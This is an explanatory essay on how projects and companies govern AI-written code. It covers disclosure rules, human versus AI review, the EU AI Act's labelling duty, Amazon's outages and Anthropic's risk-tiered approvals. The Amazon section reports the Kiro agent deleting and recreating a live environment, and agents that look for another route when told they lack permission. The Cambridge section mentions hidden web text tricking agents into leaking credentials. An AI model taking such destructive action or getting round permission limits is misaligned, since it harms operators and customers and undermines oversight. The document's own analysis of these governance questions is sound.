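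These are percentages of policies, so we can infer little from them about projects that haven't written one. In each survey, the researchers found policies for only about one in eight of the popular repositories. Smaller projects may well differ. The rules are also very new. Of 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked separately, 84 dated from 2026, and about half of the 92 had already changed at least once.

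Projects differ most over disclosure, which 48.8% of the 281 surveyed policies required. But contributors to the Python library Requests must delete any line that credits an AI as co-author and take full ownership of the code. Outside the survey, a staff policy at Cambridge uses the kernel's Assisted-by line, and Debian has voted on AI contributions.

### Rust: an AI review can advise but not approve

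The kernel project also uses AI to review patches. Posch describes a bot called Sashiko and a budget for using Meta's models, with several models examining each patch to filter out invented problems. *AI Coding Assistants* has no rule on how much weight these reviews should carry.

Rust's *LLM Usage Policy* bars teams from treating an AI review as sufficient grounds to merge or reject a change. It applies to the main repository of the Rust programming language, for the teams that have adopted it, including those responsible for the compiler and the standard library. A team can require review by at least one person or let people merge code with no review, but it can't accept an AI review in place of a required human one. Cursor's agent, which can approve low-risk pull requests by itself, would break this rule wherever human review is required.

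One advantage of forbidding AI approval, even when a change is allowed to go without review, is that everyone can see when nobody has reviewed it. An AI approval might give the impression that somebody had.

AI reviewers need a maintainer's permission to post and must use a separate, clearly labelled account that individual users can block. Their comments alone can't hold up a change. A human reviewer has to say which comments the author must address, and is responsible for that judgement, so authors don't have to satisfy a bot that may be wrong. Authors must also review their own code before posting it and after every change, whatever the AI found.

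The rules for AI-written code are stricter. A reviewer must agree in advance to look at it, and both author and reviewer must commit to understanding it fully. Outside contributors can't use AI to write code where a mistake could undermine the language's safety guarantees. If more than half of the changes merged in a six-week period are AI-written, the project stops merging AI-written changes for at least ten days. That limit may encourage careful review more than another signature would, because it restricts how much AI-written code reviewers have to understand.

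Rust's maintainers acknowledge that they can't enforce many of these clauses. They want "to remove plausible deniability", so that anyone who breaks a rule does so knowingly. Pinchart made a similar argument to the kernel developers. The maintainers also tell reviewers not to try to detect AI use, and warn that writing style is not evidence of it. Contributors who lie about using AI get a warning first, and repeat offenders may be banned.

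## Cambridge and Oxide: two staff policies and the dispute over disclosure

An employer knows its staff, chooses their tools and can discipline them, so it can set stricter rules than an open-source project that deals with strangers, with some hope that people will follow them. The University of Cambridge and the computer maker Oxide have both published rules for their staff. Both hold a person responsible for AI-written work, but Cambridge requires staff to disclose that AI helped, while Oxide is concerned about the effects of disclosure.

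### Cambridge: whoever runs the agent is the submitter

UIS DevOps' *Generative AI Usage Policy* applies to software teams in the university's information services department. It covers anything they produce with AI help, including code, documents, configuration files, images and code reviews.

A person must review all of this output, and the submitter is fully responsible for its quality and correctness. Staff must review code before they submit a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request), and documents and images before they publish or share them.

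When an agent opens the merge request, the person who ran the agent counts as the submitter and must review the changes before asking anyone else to. The rule saves the second reviewer time. A reviewer who receives a change that nobody has read must work out its purpose as well as whether it works, and the person who wrote the prompt already knows the purpose.

An AI review, such as one from GitLab's Duo assistant, does not replace human review and approval. Oxide has a similar rule, explaining that AI reviewers can make nonsensical suggestions or miss larger problems.

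At Cambridge, submitting AI-generated work counts as confirming that the review took place, and staff don't have to tick a box or sign a statement. Staff who submit unread code can't later claim that they never vouched for it, but submitting, like the kernel's signature, doesn't prove that the review happened.

Much of the policy is about passwords and access keys, because a review at the end can't undo what an agent did while working. Text hidden in a web page can manipulate an agent into sending credentials elsewhere. Staff must keep agents away from any credential that can read live data or change live systems. If an agent gains access to a real credential, staff must replace it immediately and report a security incident.

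The policy's named owner is the Tech Lead Forum, which last reviewed it in October 2026 and maintains the list of approved tools. Because the owner is a group, no individual has to answer for an outdated rule, but staff know where to send a complaint.

### Oxide: review your own code first

Oxide, which makes servers, wrote its policy in December 2025 and has since revised it. The company ranks five values that should guide the use of AI: responsibility, rigour, empathy, teamwork and urgency. It puts urgency last because it thinks too many organisations have put speed first.

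Oxide holds employees responsible for whatever they create, however much of it they automate. It reasons that an AI model is a tool acting for a person, and that nobody can hold the model accountable. It also refuses to give models human personas, because a persona might imply that the model could take responsibility.

Oxide requires engineers to review AI-generated code themselves before asking colleagues to. It treats this as part of taking responsibility, and its comments on prose suggest another reason. Readers usually assume that the writer worked harder than they will have to, so they persevere with a difficult passage. If AI generated the passage, the writer may never have read it. A code reviewer can likewise spend twenty minutes trying to understand a strange function that has no purpose.

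Once colleagues have started reviewing, the engineer should not respond to their comments by having AI regenerate all the code. Suppose the billing lead comments on three lines of the code for the £24 price. If the engineer changes only those lines, she can check and approve them, but if AI rewrites all 400 lines, her first reading is wasted and the rewrite may have introduced an error in the exemption for existing customers. A complete rewrite is sometimes the best answer to a serious criticism, but then it would be more honest to withdraw the change and start a new review.

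Oxide is stricter about prose. Staff should never use AI to write emails, chat messages or review comments, because the reader expects to hear from a person. They can't use it to write public text either, and Pangram, an AI-text detector, should classify the text as entirely human before publication. Staff may use AI to draft documentation or a detailed response to a customer's tender, where readers care more about accuracy than authorship, but they must verify that it is correct.

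### The case for disclosure and Oxide's objection

Cambridge staff must disclose AI help with any project material. They name the tool and the model in the kernel's Assisted-by line, which the kernel project itself has since dropped. A university-wide policy requires disclosure, and UIS DevOps adds that it lets the teams see which tools people use and how much of the work involves AI.

The kernel's statistics were unreliable because so many contributors left the line out. Cambridge should get more reliable figures, since it approves only two tools for project work and staff are supposed to have the tool add the line automatically, then check that it is there.

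Other projects want disclosure to help them decide how closely to review a contribution. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of open-source rules, quotes the policy of GitHub's Spec Kit, which warns that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply".

Under the heading of teamwork, Oxide argues that in some contexts, volunteering that AI generated the work "may implicitly distance oneself from the responsibility for the content" and erode trust between colleagues. If the product manager sends the directors her pricing memo with a note that Claude drafted it, they may wonder whether she believes the 3% forecast or is only passing it on. The note also gives her an excuse if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

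This is a fairly modest claim, and Oxide doesn't forbid disclosure. The company runs its public writing through a detector, so it does care who wrote something. Where authorship matters to readers, Oxide mostly keeps AI from writing the text, so there is nothing to disclose. Its disagreement with Cambridge is therefore mainly about code and working documents.

### What a reviewer can do with the label

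Some evidence suggests that a label changes how people review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who knew that code was AI-generated searched and verified more, and repaired the code better. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements as they read code that people had written before October 2021. The researchers planted faults in the code and labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. As the title indicates, the label made reviewers spend longer but did not increase their scrutiny, which is a weaker benefit because time alone doesn't find faults.

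In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with experience of code review how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation, once the changes had passed automated tests. For a reorganisation of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's work, but only 19.7% were likely to accept an AI's. The gap was smaller for documentation, at 85.4% against 66.9%. It was smaller still for security-sensitive code, at 8.4% against 5.4%, because hardly anyone would accept such code unexplained from any author.

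These answers probably exaggerate the effect of the label, since the AI question always came second and asked about additional human explanation. Respondents were also predicting their own behavior. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a label is most useful for changes that look harmless and that tests can't fully check, and least useful for code that reviewers already treat with suspicion.

Reviewers also want to know more than whether AI was involved. One respondent asks which parts AI generated and which the submitter edited by hand, to decide where to focus. Before reviewing AI-written code, about 42% look for evidence that a known person will maintain it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also surveyed 239 practitioners, found that they valued clear statements of ownership but reported a largely similar range of checks for human and AI code.

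Cambridge's line gives a reviewer little of this. It doesn't identify which lines AI wrote or which ones the submitter tested. Many open-source policies have the same weakness. Hora and colleagues counted the requirements in disclosure rules and found that only 13% asked for the extent of AI use, while 32.8% asked for the name of the tool. Another 46% asked how the contributor used AI, which could be much more helpful.

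Projects also struggle to define how much AI use is worth disclosing. Hora and Robbes found policies that depend on words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which two honest contributors could interpret differently. Cambridge avoids this by requiring disclosure of any AI assistance. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing the label if nearly every change has it. That could happen quickly in teams that use Claude Code every day.

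### Whether disclosure weakens ownership

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had completed with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. People tended to disown work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. They kept a sense of ownership when they had led the work or rewritten the output. Their willingness to disclose AI use often had little to do with ownership and depended more on community norms and fear of losing credit.

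This suggests that the distance Oxide worries about comes mostly from how someone did the work, before they decided whether to mention AI. But the survey was exploratory and did not test whether disclosing AI use makes an author less careful afterwards. Oxide's claim is a reasonable guess, and a company could test it by comparing the faults that submitters miss with and without a label.

There is better evidence that a label changes how other people treat the author. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical code and varied only what they were told about how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Some respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey also said they had stopped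 explaining their reasoning when they reviewed AI-written changes, and one called such reviews "purely transactional". Losing those explanations would hurt a junior engineer who used AI and wanted to learn.

An employee who expects this treatment has a reason to leave out the label, and those who follow the rule are penalized for their honesty. Cambridge's automatic line should reduce the problem, because nobody stands out when everyone's work has the same label. However, such a label is less useful to a reviewer. If a company mainly wants statistics, it should collect them automatically and keep them out of the review.

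A reviewer needs a more specific note than "Claude wrote this", which doesn't make clear who is responsible for the code. Suppose the submitter writes instead that Claude drafted the billing function, that she rewrote the renewal check and ran it on 20 test accounts, and that she will fix it if it fails. She has disclosed more about the AI and also accepted more responsibility, and Oxide's objection hardly applies to her note. But an agent could write the same note without anyone having run the tests, so the reviewer should ask to see the results.

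### Debian's vote

Debian is a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system. In August 2026 its developers ranked eight proposals on AI, along with "None of the above". The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat every other option in one-to-one comparisons.

The winning text, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), holds the contributor responsible for the technical quality and legal acceptability of anything they submit. Contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output, and to change it where necessary. The project encourages them to disclose AI use but does not require it. Three of the losing proposals asked for more disclosure:

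| Proposal | Rule on disclosure | Voters who preferred the winner | Voters who preferred this proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow AI-assisted contributions with conditions | Contributors should disclose when AI produced or substantially assisted a significant portion | 203 | 148 |
| Accept AI contributions for Debian-specific work | Contributors should mark AI-assisted work, and do so when in doubt | 232 | 115 |
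| Reject AI models as far as practical | Contributors must disclose any use | 272 | 127 |

The first row is the closest thing to a vote on disclosure, because both proposals allowed AI and made the contributor accountable. But they also differed in other ways, such as how specifically they required people to check licences. Most voters could apparently have accepted a disclosure rule, since 267 preferred the losing proposal to "None of the above" and 139 did not.

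That proposal even beat a more cautious one with voluntary disclosure, by 178 votes to 173. The cautious proposal treated disclosure as a courtesy to colleagues who prefer to avoid AI-assisted work, not as a way to find faults.

The vote therefore doesn't show that Debian's developers oppose disclosure. It fits better with a preference for judging all contributions by the same standards, the approach set out in the winning text. Turnout was respectable, with 425 votes from an electorate of 1,045 (Debian, 2026). *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban* (Smith, 2026) wrongly gives a figure of just over 130.

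### Article 50(4): a label, or a review and someone responsible

Debian can choose whether to require a label, but European Union law makes disclosure compulsory for certain kinds of published text. Under the second paragraph of Article 50(4) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. It need not do so if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises in order to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime are also exempt.

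The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, an amending regulation postponed other parts of the Act, but not this one. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period gave providers of existing AI systems until 2 December to meet a different duty, adding machine-readable marks to their output. An organisation that generated a text before 2 August but publishes it later must still comply.

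The EU's disclosure requirement is quite narrow. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude internal documents and private correspondence because they do not count as published. They also exclude advertisements and product descriptions, unless these make claims about, for example, health, consumer safety or sustainability. Reports for investors on a listed company's website are covered. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the AI Act means.

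The bookkeeping company's memo to its directors is outside the rule because it is internal. The email about the £24 price is probably outside it too, even if some customers live in the EU, since the price of one company's software is hardly a matter of public interest. An AI-written article on the company's website about a change in tax law would probably be covered.

To avoid labelling that article, the company would need a review that meets the European Commission's expectations: someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies. Oxide's rule against regenerating code during review addresses a similar problem, where the person approved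 a version that no longer exists.

The company must also hold editorial responsibility for the article, and should publish the identity and contact details of whoever holds it. The company can list itself or a job title, so the law does not require a named employee. The company also has the duty to label, and the guidelines do not treat employees who follow its instructions as separately responsible.

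Human review doesn't remove the duty to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A marketing team that checked every detail of a realistic AI-generated video of its chief executive would still have to disclose that the video was artificial.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). Organisations can sign a voluntary code of practice to help demonstrate compliance. Signatories commit to a policy of human review or editorial control before publication, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Organisations that don't sign must show that they comply by other means, and regulators may ask them for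 more information. A company that leaves off the label would need evidence of the review, such as a dated record of who checked which facts and which version they approved.

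## Amazon's outages and the disputed senior-engineer rule

A company that records which changes involved AI can also require someone more experienced to approve them. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon was introducing a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this. The report followed a week of problems with Amazon's shopping site and an earlier dispute about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business.

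### December 2025: Cost Explorer and the Kiro agent

On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a system used by AWS customers had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings the system ran on.

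The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, though AWS normally required it.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error" and a misconfigured AWS role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). The company said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China, The Standard reported. Amazon also told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

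These accounts are mostly compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive plan and a badly configured role can let it carry out that plan. In its replies, Amazon disputed the cause and scale of the outage but did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It also did not say whether Kiro asked the engineer first. The spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but users configure which actions it can take.

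The Financial Times had also quoted a senior AWS employee who knew of at least two outages in which engineers let an AI agent work without intervention. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson then acknowledged a second event to GeekWire but said it took place elsewhere within Amazon.

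After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. The Decoder thought this seemed inconsistent with the claim of user error. That criticism seems weak, because review by a second person also helps prevent user error. The Stack noticed that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access, which is a more serious gap. A colleague who approves an engineer's access for the afternoon may never see what the engineer's agent does with it. Approving each destructive command would be slower, but the colleague would at least see a delete command before it ran.

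### March 2026: a bad week for the shopping site

On 2 March, Amazon's shopping site showed customers the wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, relying on Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and said Amazon's AI tool Q was one of the triggers.

On 5 March, a much larger outage left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). According to the documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many as on 2 March. The documents attributed the outage to a change that someone had deployed without using the formal documentation and approval process. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week.

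Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports what the Financial Times learned from emails and a briefing document. The briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (the amount of damage a fault can do) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for e-commerce services, reportedly wrote that the meeting would introduce further safeguards, including senior sign-off for junior and mid-level engineers' AI-assisted changes.

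Someone removed the reference to AI from the briefing before the meeting. Roytburg credits the Financial Times with discovering this, while a later article in Fortune (2026) credits CNBC. The deletion doesn't show whether the reference was accurate, since a manager could have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

Amazon then published a second rebuttal, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon didn't give the date, but 2 March is the most likely date because the documents mention Q. The company also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

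The briefing's phrase "Gen-AI assisted changes" could include a change that an engineer typed by hand after asking an AI for advice, which "AI-written code" would not. Amazon could therefore be right that AI wrote none of the code, and the briefing could still be right that AI played a part.

### Whether the senior sign-off rule existed

In the same rebuttal, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a slightly narrower denial, in which Amazon disputes that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change.

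Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped or limited, which would explain both the email and the denials. This is a guess, and nobody has published the text of a rule.

Some commentators nevertheless treated the rule as established. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented it as a new requirement on top of Amazon's ordinary code review. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* said that Amazon had introduced extra senior reviews, and drew lessons for other businesses. Companies may have good reasons to require senior sign-off for AI-assisted code, but they shouldn't cite Amazon as a precedent.

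### The 90-day measures

There is more detail about a separate set of temporary measures, though it too comes from internal documents. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of its retail business. NDTV reports that the measures would last 90 days and cover about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that can directly affect customers. They had three main requirements:

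- two people must review an engineer's work before the change goes ahead
- the engineer must use an internal tool for documentation and approval
- an automated system must check the change against Amazon's central reliability rules.

These requirements depend on which system a change affects, so they apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Amazon could therefore impose them and still truthfully deny having a new approval rule for engineers using AI.

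The second requirement fits the 5 March outage closely. If the documents are right, the approval process already existed and someone deployed a change without going through it. Adding a second reviewer achieves little unless the deployment software blocks changes that have no recorded approval. The reports don't make clear whether Amazon's tool does this.

Little is known about the results. If the 90 days began with the meeting on 10 March, they ended in early June, but Amazon does not appear to have published any figures or said whether it extended the measures.

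Even a fall in outages would have been hard to interpret. Amazon acted after an unusually bad week, so the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. Extra reviews also slow engineers down, so they make fewer changes, which usually means fewer failures. A fair test would compare failures per change on the 335 systems with the rate on similar systems outside the list, and count the hours reviewers spent.

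Treadwell also promised longer-term safeguards, some using fixed rules and others using AI agents. By June, Amazon's security managers were sceptical of relying on repeated human approval. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said people asked to approve one agent action after another would "pretty quickly" do a poor job, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

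### Should AI use, seniority or possible damage trigger the extra approval?

The reported sign-off rule applied when a change was AI-assisted and its author was below senior level. The 90-day measures applied according to how much damage a change could do. Each would have applied differently to the four incidents below. The earliest is the AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted Reddit, Snapchat and many other services. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) traces it to a race condition, a fault that appears only when automated processes run in a certain order. The fault erased a network address that customers needed to reach an AWS database service. The published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code.

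| Incident | AI use as the trigger | Junior author as the trigger | Possible damage as the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage, October 2025 | No | Unknown | Yes, when someone changed the automation |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Yes, on the Financial Times's account | Unknown | Perhaps not, unless the rule treated any deletion as high-risk |
| Advice from an outdated wiki, March 2026 | Only if the rule covered advice | Unknown | Yes, if the system was on the critical list |
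| Shopping site outage, 5 March 2026 | Probably not, on Amazon's account | Unknown | Yes, but someone skipped the existing process |

A "yes" means only that the rule would have required approval. A reviewer could easily have missed the race condition, for example.

The best argument for requiring senior sign-off when AI is used is that AI lets people submit code they could not have written and may not understand. A junior engineer with an agent can produce a plausible change to a payment system in her first week. The briefing also said that best practices for some new uses of AI were "not yet fully established", which is a reasonable ground for temporary caution.

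The trigger becomes less useful as more people use AI. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. If ten junior engineers each submit three AI-assisted changes a day, and two senior engineers split the reviews at 20 minutes per change, each senior engineer spends five hours a day reviewing. They would probably start to skim, and give a risky change to the checkout no more attention than a new label on a help page.

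Amazon has since argued against defining engineers' jobs by their tools. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) includes a memo explaining why the company's new role guideline focuses on outcomes. According to the memo, any definition of good AI practice written now will look outdated within a year. The guideline covers how Amazon judges engineers, not how it approves their work, but a definition of "AI-assisted" in an approval rule would probably become outdated just as quickly.

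A seniority rule is easy to enforce because the staff directory already records each engineer's level. Seniority is also a reasonable proxy for knowing how a system fails. But senior engineers often have access to more systems, so their agents may be able to do more damage. Amazon didn't give the engineer's level in the Cost Explorer case, but it said the role had too many permissions. A rule based on job grade would not have detected that.

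Possible damage is the best trigger of the three, mainly because a company can decide in advance which systems matter and have software apply the list. Anthropic also varies human approval of its own code by risk. For the bookkeeping company's price change, the rule could require a second approver for any change to the billing folder, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Still, people are bad at predicting how far a fault will spread. Amazon said that its systems let the March error have a "broader impact than it should have", so someone had presumably underestimated it. A list of critical systems also misses destructive actions in minor ones. Few lists would rank Cost Explorer highly, but deleting a live environment deserves a second check in any system. A good rule would take into account the system, the action, and whether anyone could quickly undo the change.

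AI use could still be a secondary consideration. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a checkout change might look for different faults, as Greg Kroah-Hartman argued for the Linux kernel, but she doesn't need a separate approval rule to do that.

### How would anyone know that AI had helped?

A rule triggered by AI use depends on detecting that use, which is easiest when an agent makes the change through its own account. Brandwine told The Register that every agent at Amazon now has a separate identity, so the logs record "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" rather than just that Eric did it. If the Financial Times was right that AWS's tools previously acted as extensions of their operators, such logs would be a clear improvement.

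The log can't record every use of AI, though. An engineer might copy a function from a chatbot in her browser, accept half a line from an automatic completion and rewrite the rest, or ask an AI how a system works and then write all the code herself. A company would have to rely on her to report these uses, and the kernel project's experience with missing Assisted-by lines suggests that many people wouldn't.

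The reported Amazon rule would also give staff a stronger reason to hide their AI use than kernel contributors had, because a junior engineer who disclosed it would have to wait for a senior colleague's sign-off instead of using the ordinary process. Managers would then get a misleading picture of how often AI-assisted changes fail.

### When the fault is bad advice

The outdated wiki creates a different problem, because an engineer can follow bad AI advice without putting any AI output in the code. Amazon has not published the actual advice, but suppose the wiki lists a server as no longer in use. The AI tool infers that the server is safe to switch off, and the engineer writes the one-line command himself. A reviewer who checks the command will find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in the engineer's belief that the server is unused.

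Wharton's recommendations partly address this by calling for senior review of changes that AI suggested, as well as those it assisted, if they affect revenue, compliance or customers. A senior engineer may well know that the server is still in use. But a suggestion is even harder to detect than copied code, so the rule would work better if it covered every change to these systems.

Wharton also recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources, which would help the engineer more directly. A confident summary may hide a wiki page's age, but a link lets him see that the page was last edited in, say, 2021. If the tool inferred something the page never stated, as Amazon's wording implies, a citation isn't enough and the engineer has to check the live system.

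An approval form could ask for this evidence by adding a question about what the change relies on and how the engineer checked it. The engineer would answer that the server had received no traffic for 30 days and attach the measurement. The question works like a list of verified figures, and it applies equally to advice from an AI, a wiki or a colleague.

Wharton blames the incident on the limits of language models, which it says predict words without understanding cause and effect. This explanation seems unnecessary, because a person who read the same outdated page could have reached the same conclusion. Someone should have corrected or deleted the page. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

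### "User error" and the moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the nearest person protects the automated system and the organisation that built it. The term applies only if that person had little control over the failure, so blaming a driver for ignoring a red light would be ordinary accountability.

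Amazon's phrase "user error" shifts blame toward the engineer. Landymore argues in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* that Amazon pushes its staff to use AI but will blame any failure on the employee, never on the AI or the bosses. Amazon also had a commercial reason to defend Kiro because, as GeekWire points out, it sells such tools to AWS customers.

It is harder to judge whether the engineer had little control. If she knew how much her role allowed and told Kiro to proceed without asking, "user error" is fair. If an administrator had set up the role wrongly and she couldn't see its limits, the main error was someone else's. Amazon said the permissions were broader "than expected" but did not specify who expected what. Its known remedies, peer review and training, also changed the process, and it did not publicly name anyone. Amazon therefore treated the engineer better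 than Elish's term suggests, even if one objects to the phrase "user error".

The March statement fits the idea less well. Amazon again cited user error, but attributed it to an "engineering team" and admitted that its own systems had let the damage spread.

Amazon's main reply to its critics, as it told CRN, is that AI's involvement in the December outage was a coincidence and that another developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same error, but objects that an AI agent made this one.

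Both points are true, but neither shows whether agents make such errors more often. If most developers use AI every week, many outages will involve AI that did nothing to cause them, which helps Amazon's argument. Amazon could settle the question by publishing failures per thousand changes, with and without agents, but it hasn't done so.

Brandwine's comments in June make "coincidence" harder to accept. He described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, keep trying to delete and recreate it. He said that telling an agent it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another route, but explaining that the deletion would disrupt live systems works much better. This behaviour is strikingly similar to what happened in the Cost Explorer outage, though he wasn't discussing that incident. An engineer with excessive permissions could also delete a live environment, but most would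 hesitate first.

Amazon still wants a person to answer for what an agent does. Brandwine said that whoever deploys an agent is responsible if it causes an outage. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) when discussing regulated industries, "You can't say to the regulator, oh, AI made a mistake". IBM, by contrast, has warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web. IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of AI development.

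*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists error correction and accountability as separate roles for the person overseeing a system. It is fair to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible if they chose the task, knew the agent's permissions and could stop it. At Amazon, other people control some of these conditions, because the company sets each agent's maximum privileges. If a log shows that an agent deleted a database on Eric's behalf, it should also show who gave Eric his role and who set the agent's limits. Otherwise, an investigation will start with Eric and probably won't examine those other people's decisions.

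## Anthropic's own code: human approval by level of risk

Anthropic varies human approval according to the damage a code change could do, and lets AI approve some changes that no person has read. Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, so a separate rule for AI-assisted changes would cover nearly everything and be of little use.

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (Clinton) describes the arrangement across the company from its security team's point of view. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) is a newer account of one team, which keeps its code in a separate repository.

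### Eight times as much code to review

The 80% figure comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It is the share of merged lines of code that the company could attribute to Claude in May. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experiments.

According to the same essay, engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This figure also counts lines, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output, which the company suspects is also too high. Line count is more relevant for reviewers, though, because useless lines take just as long to read.

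If a team makes 10 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, one person can review them all in 3 hours and 20 minutes. At 80 changes of the same size, review takes almost 27 hours a day, more than three people's full-time work. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace only because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it.

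Wang reports that Anthropic's main repository went from 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Reviewing 30,000 changes at 20 minutes each would take 10,000 hours a day. Many are no doubt tiny, but Anthropic could not plausibly hire enough people to read them all carefully.

### How a change gets approved

Before anyone on the Claude Code team opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the conversation that produced it.

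Once the pull request is open, a classifier estimates its risk and sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two. Some parts of the code always need human approval. Clinton adds that entire codebases at Anthropic require strict human approval. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, still wants lawyers to judge legal risk and specialists to review security-sensitive code (Anthropic).

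The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, who may then be the only human to have looked at the change.

Meta has a similar system, RADAR, which uses a model to predict how likely each change is to cause an incident and rank it against other changes (Vaughan, *RADAR at Meta*, 2026). When Meta moved the cut-off for automatic handling from the 25th percentile of risk to the 50th, the share of eligible work it automated rose to about 60%. A person still has to decide how much risk the company will accept.

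At Anthropic, several AI reviewers then examine the pull request. Each has a narrow job, such as looking for one kind of security flaw, and can look up past incidents. On the Claude Code team, agents search for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on each finding. Only findings that pass the vote reach the engineer, and unresolved ones block the merge.

Clinton gives three reasons for using many narrow reviewers: they don't share blind spots, one can catch another's mistake, and none has to spread its attention too thinly. The first reason is doubtful if they all run on the same model. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. The blogger's logs record 51 reviews in which a different model checked a change that Claude had passed, and 29 of them found a serious bug. The logs cover one developer's projects, and the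 second model may have received mostly difficult changes. Even so, giving Claude separate instructions for each review can't remove a misunderstanding that every copy of Claude has.

When AI approves a change, the system logs the approval with the evidence and reasoning behind it. People later check a sample of these approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer must prove reliable before it can approve changes itself. At first it can only post comments for a person to approve, and the security team tests it by trying to slip malicious changes past it.

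The Claude Code team releases merged changes first to Anthropic's employees and then gradually to customers. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can quickly switch a new feature off. This is much of why lighter review is tolerable, since an error the team can undo in minutes does much less harm than one it can't.

### What the AI reviewers catch

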